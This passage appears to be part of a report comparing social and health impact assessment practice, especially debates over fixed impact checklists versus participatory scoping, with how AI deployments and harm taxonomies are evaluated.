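# Social and health impact assessment as precedents for evaluating AI deployments

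## What social and health impact assessment are, and what is assessed when AI is deployed

Social impact assessment (SIA) is the analysis, monitoring and management of the social consequences of a planned project, programme or policy. Health impact assessment (HIA) is the practice of estimating how a proposal outside health care, such as a road or a housing scheme, will affect people's health and how those effects will differ between groups, and of recommending changes. Both are related to environmental impact assessment (EIA), the legally required study of a project's environmental effects. SIA developed alongside EIA, and often within it, and HIA borrowed from it. Governments, development banks and companies use these assessments for projects such as dams, mines, pipelines and airports. Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems now similarly have to estimate in advance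 how a system will affect people, and they often begin with a list of possible harms.

### What counts as an impact

The usual definition of SIA comes from the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body. Vanclay (2003), in *International Principles For Social Impact Assessment*, developed it for the association over five years, with workshops on six continents. The definition covers intended and unintended consequences, both good and bad, and the "social change processes" that a project sets off. A social change process is a measurable change, such as population growth, that may or may not harm or benefit anyone. For example, if two hundred construction workers arrive in a village, the villagers may experience higher rents, a busier shop or little effect, depending on the village.

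Vanclay treats anything that affects people, directly or indirectly, as a matter for SIA, including their say in politics and their fears and hopes for their community. It makes sense to count fears because a project affects people well before construction starts. The Interorganizational Committee on Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment (1994), a group of American social scientists who wrote guidance for federal agencies, pointed out that a rumour of a project can be enough to make speculators buy land and interest groups organise.

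The committee defined SIA as the effort to estimate social consequences in advance. Vanclay later defined it more broadly and warned against reducing the field to that task. In the association's next guidance, *Social Impact Assessment*, Vanclay, Esteves and colleagues (2015) described SIA's primary task as improving the management of social issues throughout a project's life, from conception until after closure, and not only influencing a yes-or-no decision.

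The founding text for HIA is the WHO European Centre for Health Policy's *Health Impact Assessment* (1999), known to practitioners as the Gothenburg consensus paper. It defines HIA as any mix of procedures and tools for judging how a proposal may affect a population's health and how those effects will be distributed across the population. Many of the effects come through changes in the determinants of health, which are conditions such as income, employment, education and social support that make people more or less healthy. The paper also names four values that should govern the work: democracy, equity, sustainable development and the ethical use of evidence. The definition includes distribution for the sake of equity, since a proposal can improve average health while making one group worse off. Democracy requires assessors to consider the opinions and experience of affected people alongside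 the scientific evidence.

Social and health impact assessment overlap. Vanclay counts health among the social impacts, and companies now commonly commission one combined environmental, social and health assessment. Practitioners of HIA also disagree about when it can be done. The Gothenburg paper allows for retrospective assessments, while WHO's *Principles and Practice of Health Impact Assessment*, an undated draft that builds on it, reserves the name for work done before a proposal goes ahead and classes later work as research or evaluation.

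### From 1970 to now

SIA has its legal origin in the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to write a detailed environmental impact statement before taking any major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Social scientists could contribute to these statements because the act covered the human environment and called for the use of the social sciences. According to the Interorganizational Committee, planners of public works before NEPA considered mainly economics, assumed that money could make up for any harm, and worried little about displacing whole neighbourhoods so long as comparable housing existed elsewhere. The phrase "social impact assessment" first appeared in the early 1970s, when the Department of the Interior was preparing its impact statement on the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline.

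NEPA is a procedural law that lets an agency go ahead with a harmful project if it has studied the harm first. The agency's main legal risk, as the committee explained, is therefore failing to consider or fully analyse an impact. That gives it a reason to cover every subject a court might ask about, whether or not the subject matters at the site. In a 2025 ruling, the US Supreme Court described "litigation-averse agencies" that took ever more time and wrote ever longer statements (recounted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026).

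The council, a White House office that advises on NEPA, had issued binding regulations in 1978. Under these, social effects alone could not require an agency to write an environmental impact statement, but an agency that was writing one anyway had to discuss any social effects connected to the environmental ones. SIA was often done as part of EIA on these terms, "usually badly" according to Vanclay and colleagues.

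SIA took a different form in Canada, where the Berger Inquiry heard evidence between 1974 and 1977 in the communities along the route of a proposed gas pipeline. HIA developed later, mostly in Europe, where the Amsterdam Treaty committed the European Union to protecting health in all its policies. The Gothenburg paper on HIA followed in 1999, the international principles for SIA in 2003, and fuller SIA guidance in 2015.

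In the United States, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew every version of its NEPA regulations through an interim rule issued in February 2025, which took effect that April. It made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026, reasoning that it cannot bind other agencies now that President Trump has revoked the executive order behind the rules. Federal agencies must still comply with NEPA itself, but each now follows its own procedures. According to the *Environmental Justice Tracker* from Harvard Law School's energy and environment programme (EELP), these procedures generally narrow the effects an agency must analyse, give the public fewer chances to comment and bar new research for a review. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a law that further limits the scope and length of NEPA reviews, as well as litigation over permits (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting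 bill*, 2026).

### The steps, for a bypass near a school

SIA and HIA follow much the same steps, though the labels vary. The WHO draft, for instance, groups baseline, prediction and mitigation under "appraisal". Suppose a council plans a bypass close to a primary school to take through traffic off a town's high street.

The first step, called screening, is to decide whether the proposal needs an assessment and how thorough it should be. In HIA, the assessor quickly maps possible links between the road and health, using informed opinion and the available evidence. If the links look negligible, or if the impact is already well known, the assessor reports that and may stop there. US federal agencies sort their actions in a similar way. An action of a type that normally has no significant effect needs no study, one whose significance is unknown gets a short "environmental assessment", and one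 with significant effects gets the full statement. It would be hard to justify skipping an assessment for a main road beside a school.

Next comes scoping, in which the assessor chooses which impacts, people, places and periods to study. The pupils are an obvious choice, but the high-street shopkeepers who live off passing trade and the two years of construction before the road opens are less so. The assessor also chooses the method at this step. In what the Gothenburg paper calls a rapid appraisal, experts, decision-makers and representatives of the affected people pool what they already know. In a health impact analysis, assessors study the impacts in depth and collect new data if they need to. Scoping matters a great deal to any argument about lists, because an impact that the assessor leaves out here will probably go unmeasured later.

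The baseline describes conditions before the project. Here it might be traffic counts on both roads, noise levels in the playground, the share of pupils who walk to school and the shops' takings. Vanclay also includes the history of the place, which helps an assessor interpret how people respond. For example, a town that has already lost a dispute over a road will view the plans differently. An agency that is not allowed to carry out new research has to rely on existing figures.

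Then the assessor predicts. The Interorganizational Committee defined a forecast impact as the difference between the future with the project and the future without it. Nobody can observe either, so the committee recommended finding a similar town that built a bypass some years ago, studying what happened there and extrapolating. The assessor also works out impact pathways, the chains of causes that lead from an action to what people experience. For instance:

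- The road brings lorries past the school gate.
- Parents decide that the walk is no longer safe and start to drive.
- Their children get less exercise, and the extra cars make the walk more dangerous for the children who still walk.

Chains like this can be long. In the committee's example, a freeway extension encourages house-building, which brings more traffic, polluted air, new schools and new shops, along with the decline of a neighbourhood in the old centre. The committee concluded that it is "almost impossible to catalogue all dimensions of social impacts", though the same guidelines give agencies a list of social variables to measure.

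Mitigation means changing the proposal so that it does less harm. The council could move the route by two fields, build an underpass or keep lorries off the road at the start and end of the school day. SIA practitioners now also look for ways to increase the benefits, such as widening the pavements on the quieter high street. The assessor can only recommend these changes, and the council decides whether to make them.

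The last step is follow-up, when someone repeats the baseline measurements and compares them with the forecast. Without it, nobody finds out whether the predictions were any good. In the Gothenburg paper, an HIA "essentially ends" once the decision-makers have acted on it, and they can consider monitoring afterwards, whereas Vanclay's definition of SIA includes monitoring.

In practice, assessors rarely complete these steps in order. Both fields expect the affected people to take part during the assessment, and what they report can lead the assessor to revise earlier steps. For example, a parent might mention that half the pupils reach the school by a footpath that the new road will cut, and the assessor would then have to revise both the scope and the baseline.

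### Model, product and deployment

Suppose the same school wants an AI tutor to help its pupils with homework. An assessor could evaluate three different things, and people often call all of them "the AI".

An AI tutor may be built on a large language model, a program that a developer has trained on a vast quantity of text and that produces text in response to text. The model is general-purpose, meaning that people can put it to many uses its developer did not specify, such as tutoring, drafting contracts or writing computer code. A company then builds a product on the model. For a tutor, it might write standing instructions (give hints, not answers), add filters for unsuitable material, connect the model to a set of textbooks and design the screen that children will see. ChatGPT is also a product, which OpenAI has run on a succession of models. The deployment is the particular use of a product,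 such as a school giving the tutor to its ten-year-olds for mathematics homework, under whatever rules the teachers have set.

Tests on the model can show how often it gets fractions wrong. Tests on the product can show whether a determined child can persuade it to give answers instead of hints. Neither will show whether pupils at this school stop attempting problems on their own, or whether children without a computer at home fall behind. Those effects depend on the pupils, their homes and what the teachers do, so an evaluator has to study the deployment.

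Much of the testing of AI systems starts from a harm taxonomy, a list of harms that a system might cause, sorted by type. Typical categories are discrimination, false information, breaches of privacy and help for criminals. A tester picks a category, writes or collects prompts that might elicit the harm, runs them through the model and scores the replies. Choosing the taxonomy corresponds to scoping in impact assessment, because it determines what the tester will look for. Some governments and companies also use an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a documented study of an automated system's likely effects, often in the form of a questionnaire. An AIA usually covers one use of one system, so it is more like the assessment of the bypass.

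### The argument from precedent

Practitioners of SIA and HIA came to distrust fixed lists of impacts. The case for carrying that distrust over to AI rests on three premises:

1. Fixed checklists failed in SIA and HIA.
2. They failed for identifiable reasons.
3. Those reasons hold for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code.

If all of this is true, anyone who evaluates generative AI against a fixed harm taxonomy should expect similar failures. That is a reason to prefer context-specific evaluation, which studies one deployment in its setting, with its actual users and the people it affects.

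A fixed checklist is set before the inquiry and limits what the inquiry looks at. A reminder list only prompts the assessor's memory, and the assessor can add or drop items. The WHO draft recommends something like a reminder list: assessors may use a checklist to identify impacts, and may find more by reading the literature and interviewing people who know the place. The argument concerns only fixed checklists. Saying that they "failed" could also mean different things, each of which needs its own evidence: assessors may have missed impacts that later occurred, padded their reports with impacts that nobody at the site would feel, or ticked every box without altering the decision.

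An argument against assessing a fixed list of impacts has to rest on problems caused by fixing the list. For example, the same change can harm people in one town and not in the next, or impacts can set off further impacts that nobody wrote down beforehand. An assessment can also go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as the developer paying the assessor or the council choosing the route before the study began, but these would have harmed an open-ended inquiry just as much.

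Whether such reasons hold for generative AI depends partly on what is being assessed. An assessor can visit the bypass's route and neighbours, or the school tutor's pupils and teachers, but the underlying model has no site until somebody deploys it. A list drawn up so far from any user may miss more than a road planner's list would, but a developer with no site to visit may have little else to go on. For proposals too broad to study in depth, HIA has a procedure that the WHO European Centre for Health Policy called a health impact review. This is a summary estimate of the most significant impacts, based largely on published analyses of similar policies, so it works only where somebody has studied such policies.

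## Lists of social impacts and the objections to them

In its 1994 guidelines, the Interorganizational Committee on Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment gave US federal agencies a list of 30 social variables to consider. The list is a good example of how a checklist works, and critics of such lists later objected to it.

### How the 1994 matrix works

A social variable, for the committee, is a feature of a community that an assessor can measure and that a project may change. The committee sorted its variables under five headings:

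| Heading | Number of variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Population characteristics | 5 | population change, temporary workers, seasonal residents |
| Community and institutional structures | 9 | voluntary associations, employment and income, size of local government |
| Political and social resources | 4 | distribution of power, quality of local leadership |
| Individual and family changes | 8 | trust in institutions, family and friendship networks |
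| Community resources | 4 | land use, infrastructure |

The variables are the rows of a matrix, and the columns are four stages of a project's life: planning, construction, operation and closure. For each of the 120 cells, the assessor should work out how large the impact would be and how much it would matter.

The columns are there because a project affects people differently at each stage. In the committee's example of a hazardous waste site, people may worry about their health as soon as they hear of the plan. Temporary workers arrive during construction, residents' trust in institutions may change once the site is running, and the local government may grow or shrink when the site closes.

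During scoping, the assessor selects the variables that deserve more work, so not all 120 cells need in-depth study. The criteria include how likely an impact is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it would cause further impacts.

The committee's claims about the matrix are hard to reconcile. It wrote that going through every variable at every stage "ensures that no critical areas are overlooked", but warned in the next sentence that the matrix does not include every variable that might matter. It had already called the variables "suggestive and illustrative", and it thought a full catalogue of social impacts almost impossible. An incomplete list cannot ensure that an assessor overlooks nothing critical. At most, it keeps the assessor from forgetting the combinations it contains, such as what happens to employment when a plant closes.

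The matrix has no row for illness, noise or rents. The committee mentioned housing and health services when it described its five headings, but an assessor using the matrix would have to fit them under "change in community infrastructure" or "perceptions of risk, health, and safety".

### Vanclay's critique

In *Conceptualising social impacts* (2002), Vanclay examined the existing lists, including the committee's, and found them "inadequate and contradictory". They suited single projects better than policies or programmes. They also concentrated on harms and unintended consequences, even though projects can benefit people and some effects are intended.

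*The social impacts of products* (Rainock, Everett and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on how products change people's lives, reports that Vanclay also thought the lists reflected their authors' "prejudices and biases" and were inconsistent with one another. The 1994 guidelines contain some evidence of this inconsistency. The committee mentioned three other ways of dividing up social variables, and they do not match. For example, one has a category for attitudes, beliefs and values, while another has a category for conflicts between residents and newcomers.

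Vanclay's most important criticism was that many of the variables measured the outcomes of social change processes rather than impacts, which in his view are things that a person or a community experiences. For instance, the committee's matrix has a row for voluntary associations, but the existence of a village choir is not an impact. The choir would experience an impact if half its singers moved away.

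Vanclay then drew up a list of some 80 impacts, and cautioned readers against using it as a checklist. *Social Impact Assessment methods* (2002), a handout from a training manual on EIA, lists 60 impacts adapted from related work by Vanclay, 36 for individuals and households and 24 for communities. The list starts with death and includes stress, family violence, annoyance at dust and strangers, "homeliness" and the loss of a local language. Most of these are much closer to what people experience than the rows of the 1994 matrix are. For example, the committee listed "relocated populations", while the handout lists disrupted social networks and the question "do I belong here?"

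However, processes are hard to keep off a list altogether. The *EIA Training Resource Manual*, which contains the handout, explains that some practitioners count only what people experience, such as stress or hunger, as an impact, and treat overcrowding as a cause. The handout still lists "density and crowding" as an impact. The manual acknowledges that not all practitioners would agree with the classification and advises trainers to check how relevant the list is to their own country.

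Rainock and colleagues found that the lists in use, including Vanclay's, had little or no empirical research behind their categories. They therefore built a better-supported list by gathering studies from the social sciences and engineering and sorting the effects documented there into eleven themes.

In their 2015 guidance, Vanclay and colleagues turned his earlier caution into a rule, writing that SIA "cannot start with a checklist of potential impacts". Because they define impacts so broadly, they expect an assessor to learn first about the project and about what matters to the people near it. Immediately afterwards, they listed eight kinds of impact to give readers some sense of what social impacts are: people's way of life, culture, community, political systems, environment, health, rights, and fears and aspirations. These categories are so broad that they work better as prompts than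 as items to check off.

### The same tick in a town and a city

Suppose one developer brings 500 construction workers to a town of 4,000 people, and another brings 500 to a city of 400,000. The assessors for both projects mark the same cell of the 1994 matrix, the one for temporary workers during construction. To compare the effects on the two places, assume that both have one home for every 2.5 people and one doctor for every 2,000 people, that 3% of the homes are empty, and that the workers live two to a home.

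| | Town of 4,000 | City of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers as a share of residents | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| Empty homes before the workers arrive | 48 | 4,800 |
| Homes the workers need | 250 | 250 |
| Result | 202 homes short | 4,550 homes still empty |
| People per doctor afterwards | 2,250 | about 2,003 |

Hardly anyone in the city would notice, but in the town the workers would have to outbid existing tenants or live in a camp, and each doctor would have 250 more patients. Prices in the shops would probably rise too. Vanclay and colleagues point out that project workers' wages usually keep up with the inflation a project causes, while their neighbours' incomes do not. Shops and cafés may also lose staff to better-paid jobs on the site.

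But population alone does not determine the impact. If the town's mill closed last year and 300 homes are empty, the workers would fit into them and the landlords would benefit. If the developer in the city puts all 500 workers into one neighbourhood of 4,000 people, that neighbourhood could have the town's problems while the city's averages barely change. Even within the town, higher rents harm tenants and benefit their landlords.

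The committee understood this, and its guidelines describe a community where 500 incoming workers could live in vacant housing but 1,000 could not. An assessor who recorded the size and significance of the impact in the cell, as the committee intended, would reach different answers for the town and the city. The example is therefore a stronger objection to ticking boxes than to the matrix itself. Still, the row for temporary workers has no instruction to count empty homes. The assessor has to know to do that already, or hear about it from a resident.

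### Four objections and what can be said in reply

Critics of fixed lists tend to run several complaints together. It helps to separate four of them:

1. **Omission.** The list lacks an impact that matters at the site.
2. **Mistaking a process for an impact.** The assessor records a change, such as population growth, without finding out what it does to anyone.
3. **Experts choosing alone.** The people who write the list decide what counts as an impact, and the people who will live with the project have no say.
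4. **False completeness.** Whoever works through the list comes to believe that it covers everything.

Someone could accept one of these objections and reject the others, and each could apply to a taxonomy of AI harms as well as to a list of the social impacts of dams.

#### Omission

Vanclay and colleagues describe a project that built several large dams in the mountains. The reservoirs flooded land where traditional healers gathered medicinal plants, which nobody had considered in advance. A general list of the impacts of dams is unlikely to include the loss of medicinal plants. Adding it afterwards would help only at the next site with healers, and that site would have its own peculiarities.

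Lists of affected people can have the same problem. In one resettlement scheme, the government required compensation to go into the bank accounts of male heads of households. Polygamy was common there, and the scheme left the men's second and third wives badly off because the assessors had not thought of them. A list with an entry for "women" or "households" might not have helped, because the problem came from how these particular households worked.

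But people who work without a list forget things too. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that had mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those that were relevant to them. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, only 6.0 of which matched something they had already written down. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest.

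These students were listing their own aims, which they should have known better than an assessor knows an unfamiliar town. Some may have ticked items only because the list suggested them, but that would not easily explain why they ranked so many of those items near the top. A few students had also written down objectives that the list lacked. These results suggest that an assessor should ask open questions first and then show the list.

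The list may not have to be long. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments in which people produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw only the names of categories. Challenging people to do better also helped, if the researchers warned them that they had missed something important. A few headings, such as Vanclay's eight, might therefore provide some of the benefit of 80 separate items.

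#### Mistaking a process for an impact

In the example of the 500 workers, an assessor who writes "population up 12.5%" has described a change in the town without saying whether anyone is better or worse off. An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and treat growth as harmful in a shrinking town that badly needs new families.

Processes are still worth keeping on a list because they are easier to measure than impacts. An assessor can find population figures in a census, but no register lists people who feel less at home than they used to. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* explains that assessors use basic dimensions of social change as reference points because many impacts are difficult to measure directly. The committee likewise recommended records that officials update frequently, such as land transfers, because they allow an assessor to follow a project's effects as they happen.

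Standard variables also let assessors compare places. The committee's method of forecasting from similar communities works only if somebody measured the same things in both places. If one assessor records rents and another records how residents feel about newcomers, a third cannot learn much by comparing their reports. Vanclay and colleagues also want a carefully chosen set of indicators for the baseline, for much the same reason.

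The best answer to the objection is to treat the process as the beginning of an impact pathway. Vanclay and colleagues draw the pathway as a loop, in which a project sets off a social change process, people experience impacts, and their responses set off further changes. "Temporary workers" is a good entry on a list if the assessor then asks where the workers will live, whom they will compete with and how those people will respond.

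#### Experts choosing alone

Outsiders can badly misjudge what people value. In another of Vanclay and colleagues' cases, developers planned to destroy land that was sacred to an Indigenous group. They expected some opposition but thought that enough benefits would win approval. The group's traditional healers cursed the project and forbade their people to work on it, so the developers had to bring in workers from elsewhere. This caused tension and further impacts, and local people got few of the benefits. An expert could have marked "effects on cultural resources" on the committee's matrix without foreseeing this.

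Residents can also misjudge risks. Vanclay and colleagues describe a mining company that planned to send ore by rail through crowded townships. Some residents worried about dust from the open wagons, but investigators found that diesel fumes from the locomotives were a greater health risk. The greatest danger was where people crossed the existing track, because traffic there would rise from one train a day to more than one an hour. Assessors who studied only residents' complaints might have given the crossings too little attention. Still, Vanclay and colleagues do not conclude that the assessors should have ignored the dust, since fear is itself an impact and affects how people behave towards a project.

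The committee also argued for expertise because groups with little power often do not take part in the early stages of a project, and their spokespeople do not always represent them. It said assessors should seek these groups out through interviews and surveys, and it expected experienced assessors to raise issues that neither the public nor the agency had noticed.

A published list can even protect residents from experts. *SIA reviewers (in Australia) need different guidelines* (2019), a letter to a journal, points out that developers usually pay for the first assessment of their own projects, and that their interests may influence which impacts the assessor focuses on. An assessor who is free to choose any topics can more easily leave out an awkward one, but if a standard list includes noise and the report does not mention it, a resident can ask why. The objection is therefore strongest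 when experts write the list and nobody else can change it. Residents could also write a list or add to one.

#### False completeness

An incomplete list need not do much harm as long as its users know it is incomplete. But the committee itself reported research showing that experts given a partial list of impacts tended to assume it was complete, and that most of them failed to notice what was missing. This finding fits poorly with the committee's promise that the matrix would keep assessors from overlooking anything critical.

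Psychologists had found something similar with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can go wrong into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues reported that people were "quite insensitive" to omissions from a tree. People also thought a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. The way a list of impacts divides up a subject may likewise affect how much weight readers give that subject. The committee's matrix has nine rows for community and institutional structures and none for illness. A reader could easily take that as a judgement about which matters more, although it may only reflect the interests of the social scientists who drew it up.

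An entry can also look complete when the assessor has done little work on it. The 2019 letter says that SIAs often omit public health, and that listing medical services and a few rates of illness is no substitute for considering it. An assessor who has entered the number of local clinics under "health" may see no need to ask whether the project will widen inequality and so make people less healthy.

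Warning people that a list is incomplete may help. In the 2010 experiments by Bond and colleagues, people did better when the researchers told them that important items were missing, so a list could end with the same message and some blank rows. The committee's other safeguard was monitoring. It told agencies to expect "surprises" that the assessment had not covered, and to plan how they would respond.

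Against all four objections, a defender of lists can also argue that they are cheaper to use than an open inquiry. An official can go through 30 rows at a desk, while an open inquiry needs visits, interviews and perhaps separate meetings for people who cannot speak freely in public, which a small council may not be able to afford. But the saving is smaller than it looks. The committee observed that an experienced assessor can identify the likely impacts fairly quickly, and that most of the effort goes into working out how significant they are. A list does little to reduce that effort, and a long one may increase it by adding impacts to evaluate.

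### How far SIA moved away from checklists

Vanclay's *Principles for social impact assessment* (2006) gives some support to the view that SIA shifted from expert checklists to participation. It compares two documents from 2003, the international principles and a revised version of the US guidelines. Vanclay judged the US document "positivist/technocratic", which means roughly that it treats impacts as facts for trained experts to measure. Vanclay called the international one "democratic, participatory and constructivist", where "constructivist" means that what counts as an impact depends partly on how the people concerned understand it. Vanclay was not a neutral judge, having written the international principles, but found deficiencies in both documents.

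The two traditions differ in how much they trust experts to identify impacts. In the international principles, Vanclay held that people have a right to be involved in decisions about projects that will affect their lives, and that experts' opinions should not be the only consideration. The principles also state that knowledge of the social world can never be complete, because that world keeps changing and varies from place to place. If so, nobody could ever finish a list of impacts. The committee, by contrast, wrote in 1994 that a social scientist would be able to identify "the full range of important impacts", and that assessors should treat what people say at public meetings as possible impacts to check by other means.

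However, the 1994 guidelines did more than list impacts. Public involvement is the first of their ten steps and the first of their nine principles. The Interorganizational Committee told agencies to begin planning by finding every group that a project might affect, and to interview representatives of each because public meetings were not enough. It gave high priority to the impacts that the public thought important, and said that the people affected should ideally help choose the variables. The committee again intended its 2003 revision partly for communities that wanted to carry out their own assessments or check an agency's.

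The order of events does not fit the story very well either, because participation and lists existed side by side for decades. The Berger Inquiry was taking evidence in Canadian communities in the 1970s, some twenty years before the committee published its matrix. Lists were in use around the same time, such as the checklist for highway locations in a report on social impacts published by the Government of Canada (1981).

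Lists remain in use despite the rule against starting with one. The 2015 guidance that contains the rule also has 91 questions for people who review SIA reports, such as whether the assessor justified each social indicator. These questions are mostly about how the assessor did the work, so they do not restrict which impacts the assessor may find. The 2019 letter describes them as useful reminders for assessors, but expresses doubt that busy officials without a background in social science would get through all 91. HIA assessors still use checklists for screening.

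The 1994 guidelines and the 2015 guidance differ more clearly in when the list appears and who can change it. Under the 1994 guidelines, an assessor could begin with the committee's variables, and the public could either help select from them or comment on a selection made by officials. Under the 2015 guidance, the assessor draws up an interim list during scoping, using similar projects, expert judgement and, above all, suggestions from local people. The assessor can then add issues while the study is under way. Canadian federal assessments now include a comparable step. According to the Government of Canada's *Analyzing Health, Social and Economic Effects under the Impact Assessment Act*, the responsible agency prepares a summary of issues from the developer's description of the project and comments from Indigenous groups and other participants.

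The 2015 guidance also gives residents more authority over the results. Vanclay and colleagues argue that only local people can decide whether an impact is acceptable to them. They admit that this can be difficult because residents may disagree with one another, distrust the process or prefer not to take part.

These documents show what leading practitioners recommended, which may differ from what assessors did. The rule against starting with a checklist rests mainly on reasoning from a definition. If anything people value can be an impact, no list can contain every impact in advance. That is a good argument against treating a list as complete, but it does not show that assessors who start with a list and then talk to people miss more impacts than assessors who start without one. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of assessment with what happened after the projects went ahead.

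## Screening checklists in health impact assessment

HIA practitioners often begin with a checklist, which Vanclay and colleagues told SIA practitioners not to do. Public Health Scotland, the national public health agency, published a current example, the *Health Impact checklist*, on 26 November 2025. The agency intends it for a workshop where people with an interest in a proposal look for its possible impacts. Assessors can also use it for screening, the step where they decide whether to do an HIA.

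In the workshop, the list serves as a reminder, and participants can still raise impacts it leaves out. In screening, the answers can end the inquiry. If an official goes through the list alone, finds nothing that applies and closes the file, an impact missing from the list may never be considered.

### Inside a Scottish screening workshop

Douglas (2016), in *Health Impact Assessment Guidance for Practitioners*, explained how to run such a workshop with an earlier Scottish checklist. Where no rule already requires an HIA, the assessor starts with four questions:

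1. Is the proposal likely to affect health, wellbeing or health inequalities?
2. Is there an opportunity to influence the proposal?
3. Is an HIA likely to provide information that would help with the decision?
4. Are there resources to do one?

If the answer to any of these questions is a definite no, an HIA isn't done. Only the first question is about health, so a decision not to do an HIA doesn't mean that the proposal is harmless. For example, if the council has already signed an unbreakable contract for the bypass, the answer to the second question is no, even if many lorries will pass the school.

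Douglas thought that the first question could be the hardest, and suggested that a group work through the checklist to answer it. The checklist has 15 entries for groups of people, such as carers, homeless people and people in remote places, plus a blank entry for others. It also lists 33 determinants of health under five headings: health-related behaviour, the social environment, the physical environment, services and equality. It is slightly longer than the 1994 matrix for SIA and, unlike the matrix, has an entry for housing.

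The bigger difference is that a group uses the checklist. Douglas wanted this because one person working alone "cannot identify all the relevant impacts". Between 6 and 12 people each get a copy, ideally with a facilitator and a scribe. At least some of them should know the proposal well, and preferably have helped to draw it up.

The group first works out whom the proposal would affect, including anyone it would leave out, and then considers the groups of people on the list. Next, everyone spends about ten minutes going through the determinants alone and noting possible impacts, which the group then discusses. The group tries to agree whether each impact is good or bad, and for whom. The scribe also records how the group thinks each impact would come about, which is the start of an impact pathway. In the bypass workshop, a parent who reads the entry for physical activity might think of the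 footpath that the road will cut, and a shopkeeper who reads the entry for income might mention passing trade.

Experiments by Bond, Carlson and Keeney suggested that people should think for themselves before looking at a list. Douglas's workshop roughly follows that order for the groups of people, but not for the determinants.

Screening can then end in three ways:

| What the group finds | What happens next | How this might look for the bypass |
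|---|---|---|
| No significant impacts are likely | Nothing further | The council has moved the route well away from the school and the shops |
| Impacts are likely, but the remedies are obvious | The group decides who should carry them out | The road cuts a footpath, and an underpass would reconnect it |
| Impacts may be significant, and the group is unsure which matter most or what to change | The assessor sets the terms for further study | Nobody knows how many parents would start to drive |

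With the second outcome, screening replaces the assessment. The Health Development Agency's *Deciding if a health impact assessment is required (screening for HIA)* describes an example from England in the early 2000s, in which three housing associations each chose a piece of their own work, such as the regeneration of an estate, and screened it in a workshop with clients and public health practitioners. All three decided against going further because the workshop had already shown them much that they could improve. That may well have been sensible, but each association also had an interest in stopping there, since going further would have meant more work for it.

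Screeners of a proposed stadium at Falmer, near Brighton, came to the opposite decision. They used a questionnaire, a literature review, a site visit and maps of deprivation, schools, roads and other local features. They expected large benefits for the area, but recommended further study of traffic, noise and parking. Their method included no public input.

### Lists that a city writes for itself

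WHO gave cities less to tick. The screening framework in WHO's *Health Impact Assessment Toolkit for Cities* (2005) has five columns of criteria, and each city turns the ones that matter locally into questions. The columns cover:

- how significant the proposal is
- what its effects on health would be like, such as how long they would last
- which determinants of health it would change
- which vulnerable people it would affect
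- whether the city has the staff, money, data and time for an assessment

A city with a busy port, for example, might write several questions about noise and air quality, while one with many elderly residents might write more about isolation. This partly answers the complaint that general lists overlook local conditions, but it depends on the questions being written by people who know the place. WHO suggested a screening team of public health professionals, planners, other experts and local authorities. It mentioned representatives of the affected communities only as possible stakeholders in the next step, scoping.

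WHO's screeners can skip an HIA if the proposal's effects are negligible. Their only other reason for skipping one is that the effects are already known or the proposal "is not negotiable". This second reason combines two very different situations. If a council gave that reason for a bypass, a resident could not tell whether officials understood the road's effects or had already made up their minds.

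The toolkit also has a checklist for scoping, most of which is about how to run the assessment. The assessors write down which parts of the proposal are open to change, which places and people it will affect, who will make the decision and when, and the budget for the assessment. They only have to give their "initial thoughts" on the effects themselves. Like the 91 review questions in the 2015 guidance on SIA, the checklist does little to restrict which impacts the assessors find.

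Van Reeuwijk-Werkhorst and van Herten's chapter in *The Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessment* is about a checklist that Leiden, in the Netherlands, had for screening urban plans. Officials in Helsingborg, Sweden, saw that they could assess each plan for regenerating a poor district, but did not do so systematically. According to WHO's toolkit, the city then began to develop and test its own screening tool so that it could apply HIA to all major proposals.

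### Mini and maxi assessments

Screening would matter less if a thorough HIA were cheap. In 2001, Parry and Stevens proposed that assessors use "mini" assessments routinely and keep rigorous "maxi" ones for the rest. WHO listed both words as alternative names for its own two levels, rapid and comprehensive appraisal, and it divided the rapid level in two:

| | Rapid, at a desk | Rapid, with a workshop | Comprehensive |
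|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours to days | 1–2 months | Months to years |
| Who takes part | Mostly officials | Officials and stakeholders, for half a day | Stakeholders throughout |
| Evidence | Existing data and studies | Existing data and studies, and what participants know | New data, such as a survey of residents, as well as the rest |

A steering group chooses the level of assessment during scoping, so a yes at screening can lead to anything from an afternoon's work to a study that lasts for years.

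Having more than one level makes sense because a council that needed a year for every assessment would do very few, and many would arrive after the decision. But an assessor working at a desk is least likely to find effects that nobody has studied, since published reviews won't mention, for example, the footpath to a particular school. A mini assessment may therefore miss effects that would justify a maxi one.

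Sweden screened all government policies, and the Health Development Agency reported that this was practical only as a desk exercise that relied heavily on standard checklists.

Some evidence from Scotland suggests that workshops identify issues that desk work misses. Mitchell and Douglas (2021), in *Integrating Assessments*, recalled that in 2010 most of the Scottish Government's impact assessments were desk exercises, often done by one person. They developed a combined assessment of health, inequality and human rights that began with a checklist workshop, and piloted it on seven government health policies and three from health boards. All participants said it had added value, and 80% said they had identified new issues, even though some of the policies were at a late stage.

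These are the developers' own results, based on what participants told them, so the results do not show how important the new issues were or whether any of the predicted effects occurred. Mitchell and Douglas did not report a comparison with a workshop that had no checklist, so the new issues may have come from the checklist, from the guide participants received beforehand, or just from bringing together people with different experience.

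### How proposals slip through

North Tyneside Council, in the north of England, used a screening tool that could miss serious harms when benefits offset them. According to the Health Development Agency, officers brought their own departments' strategies to a workshop and answered 16 questions about social and economic factors. They weighed the good effects against the bad and scored the overall effect from -4 to +4. A score at either extreme allowed them to go on to more detailed questions.

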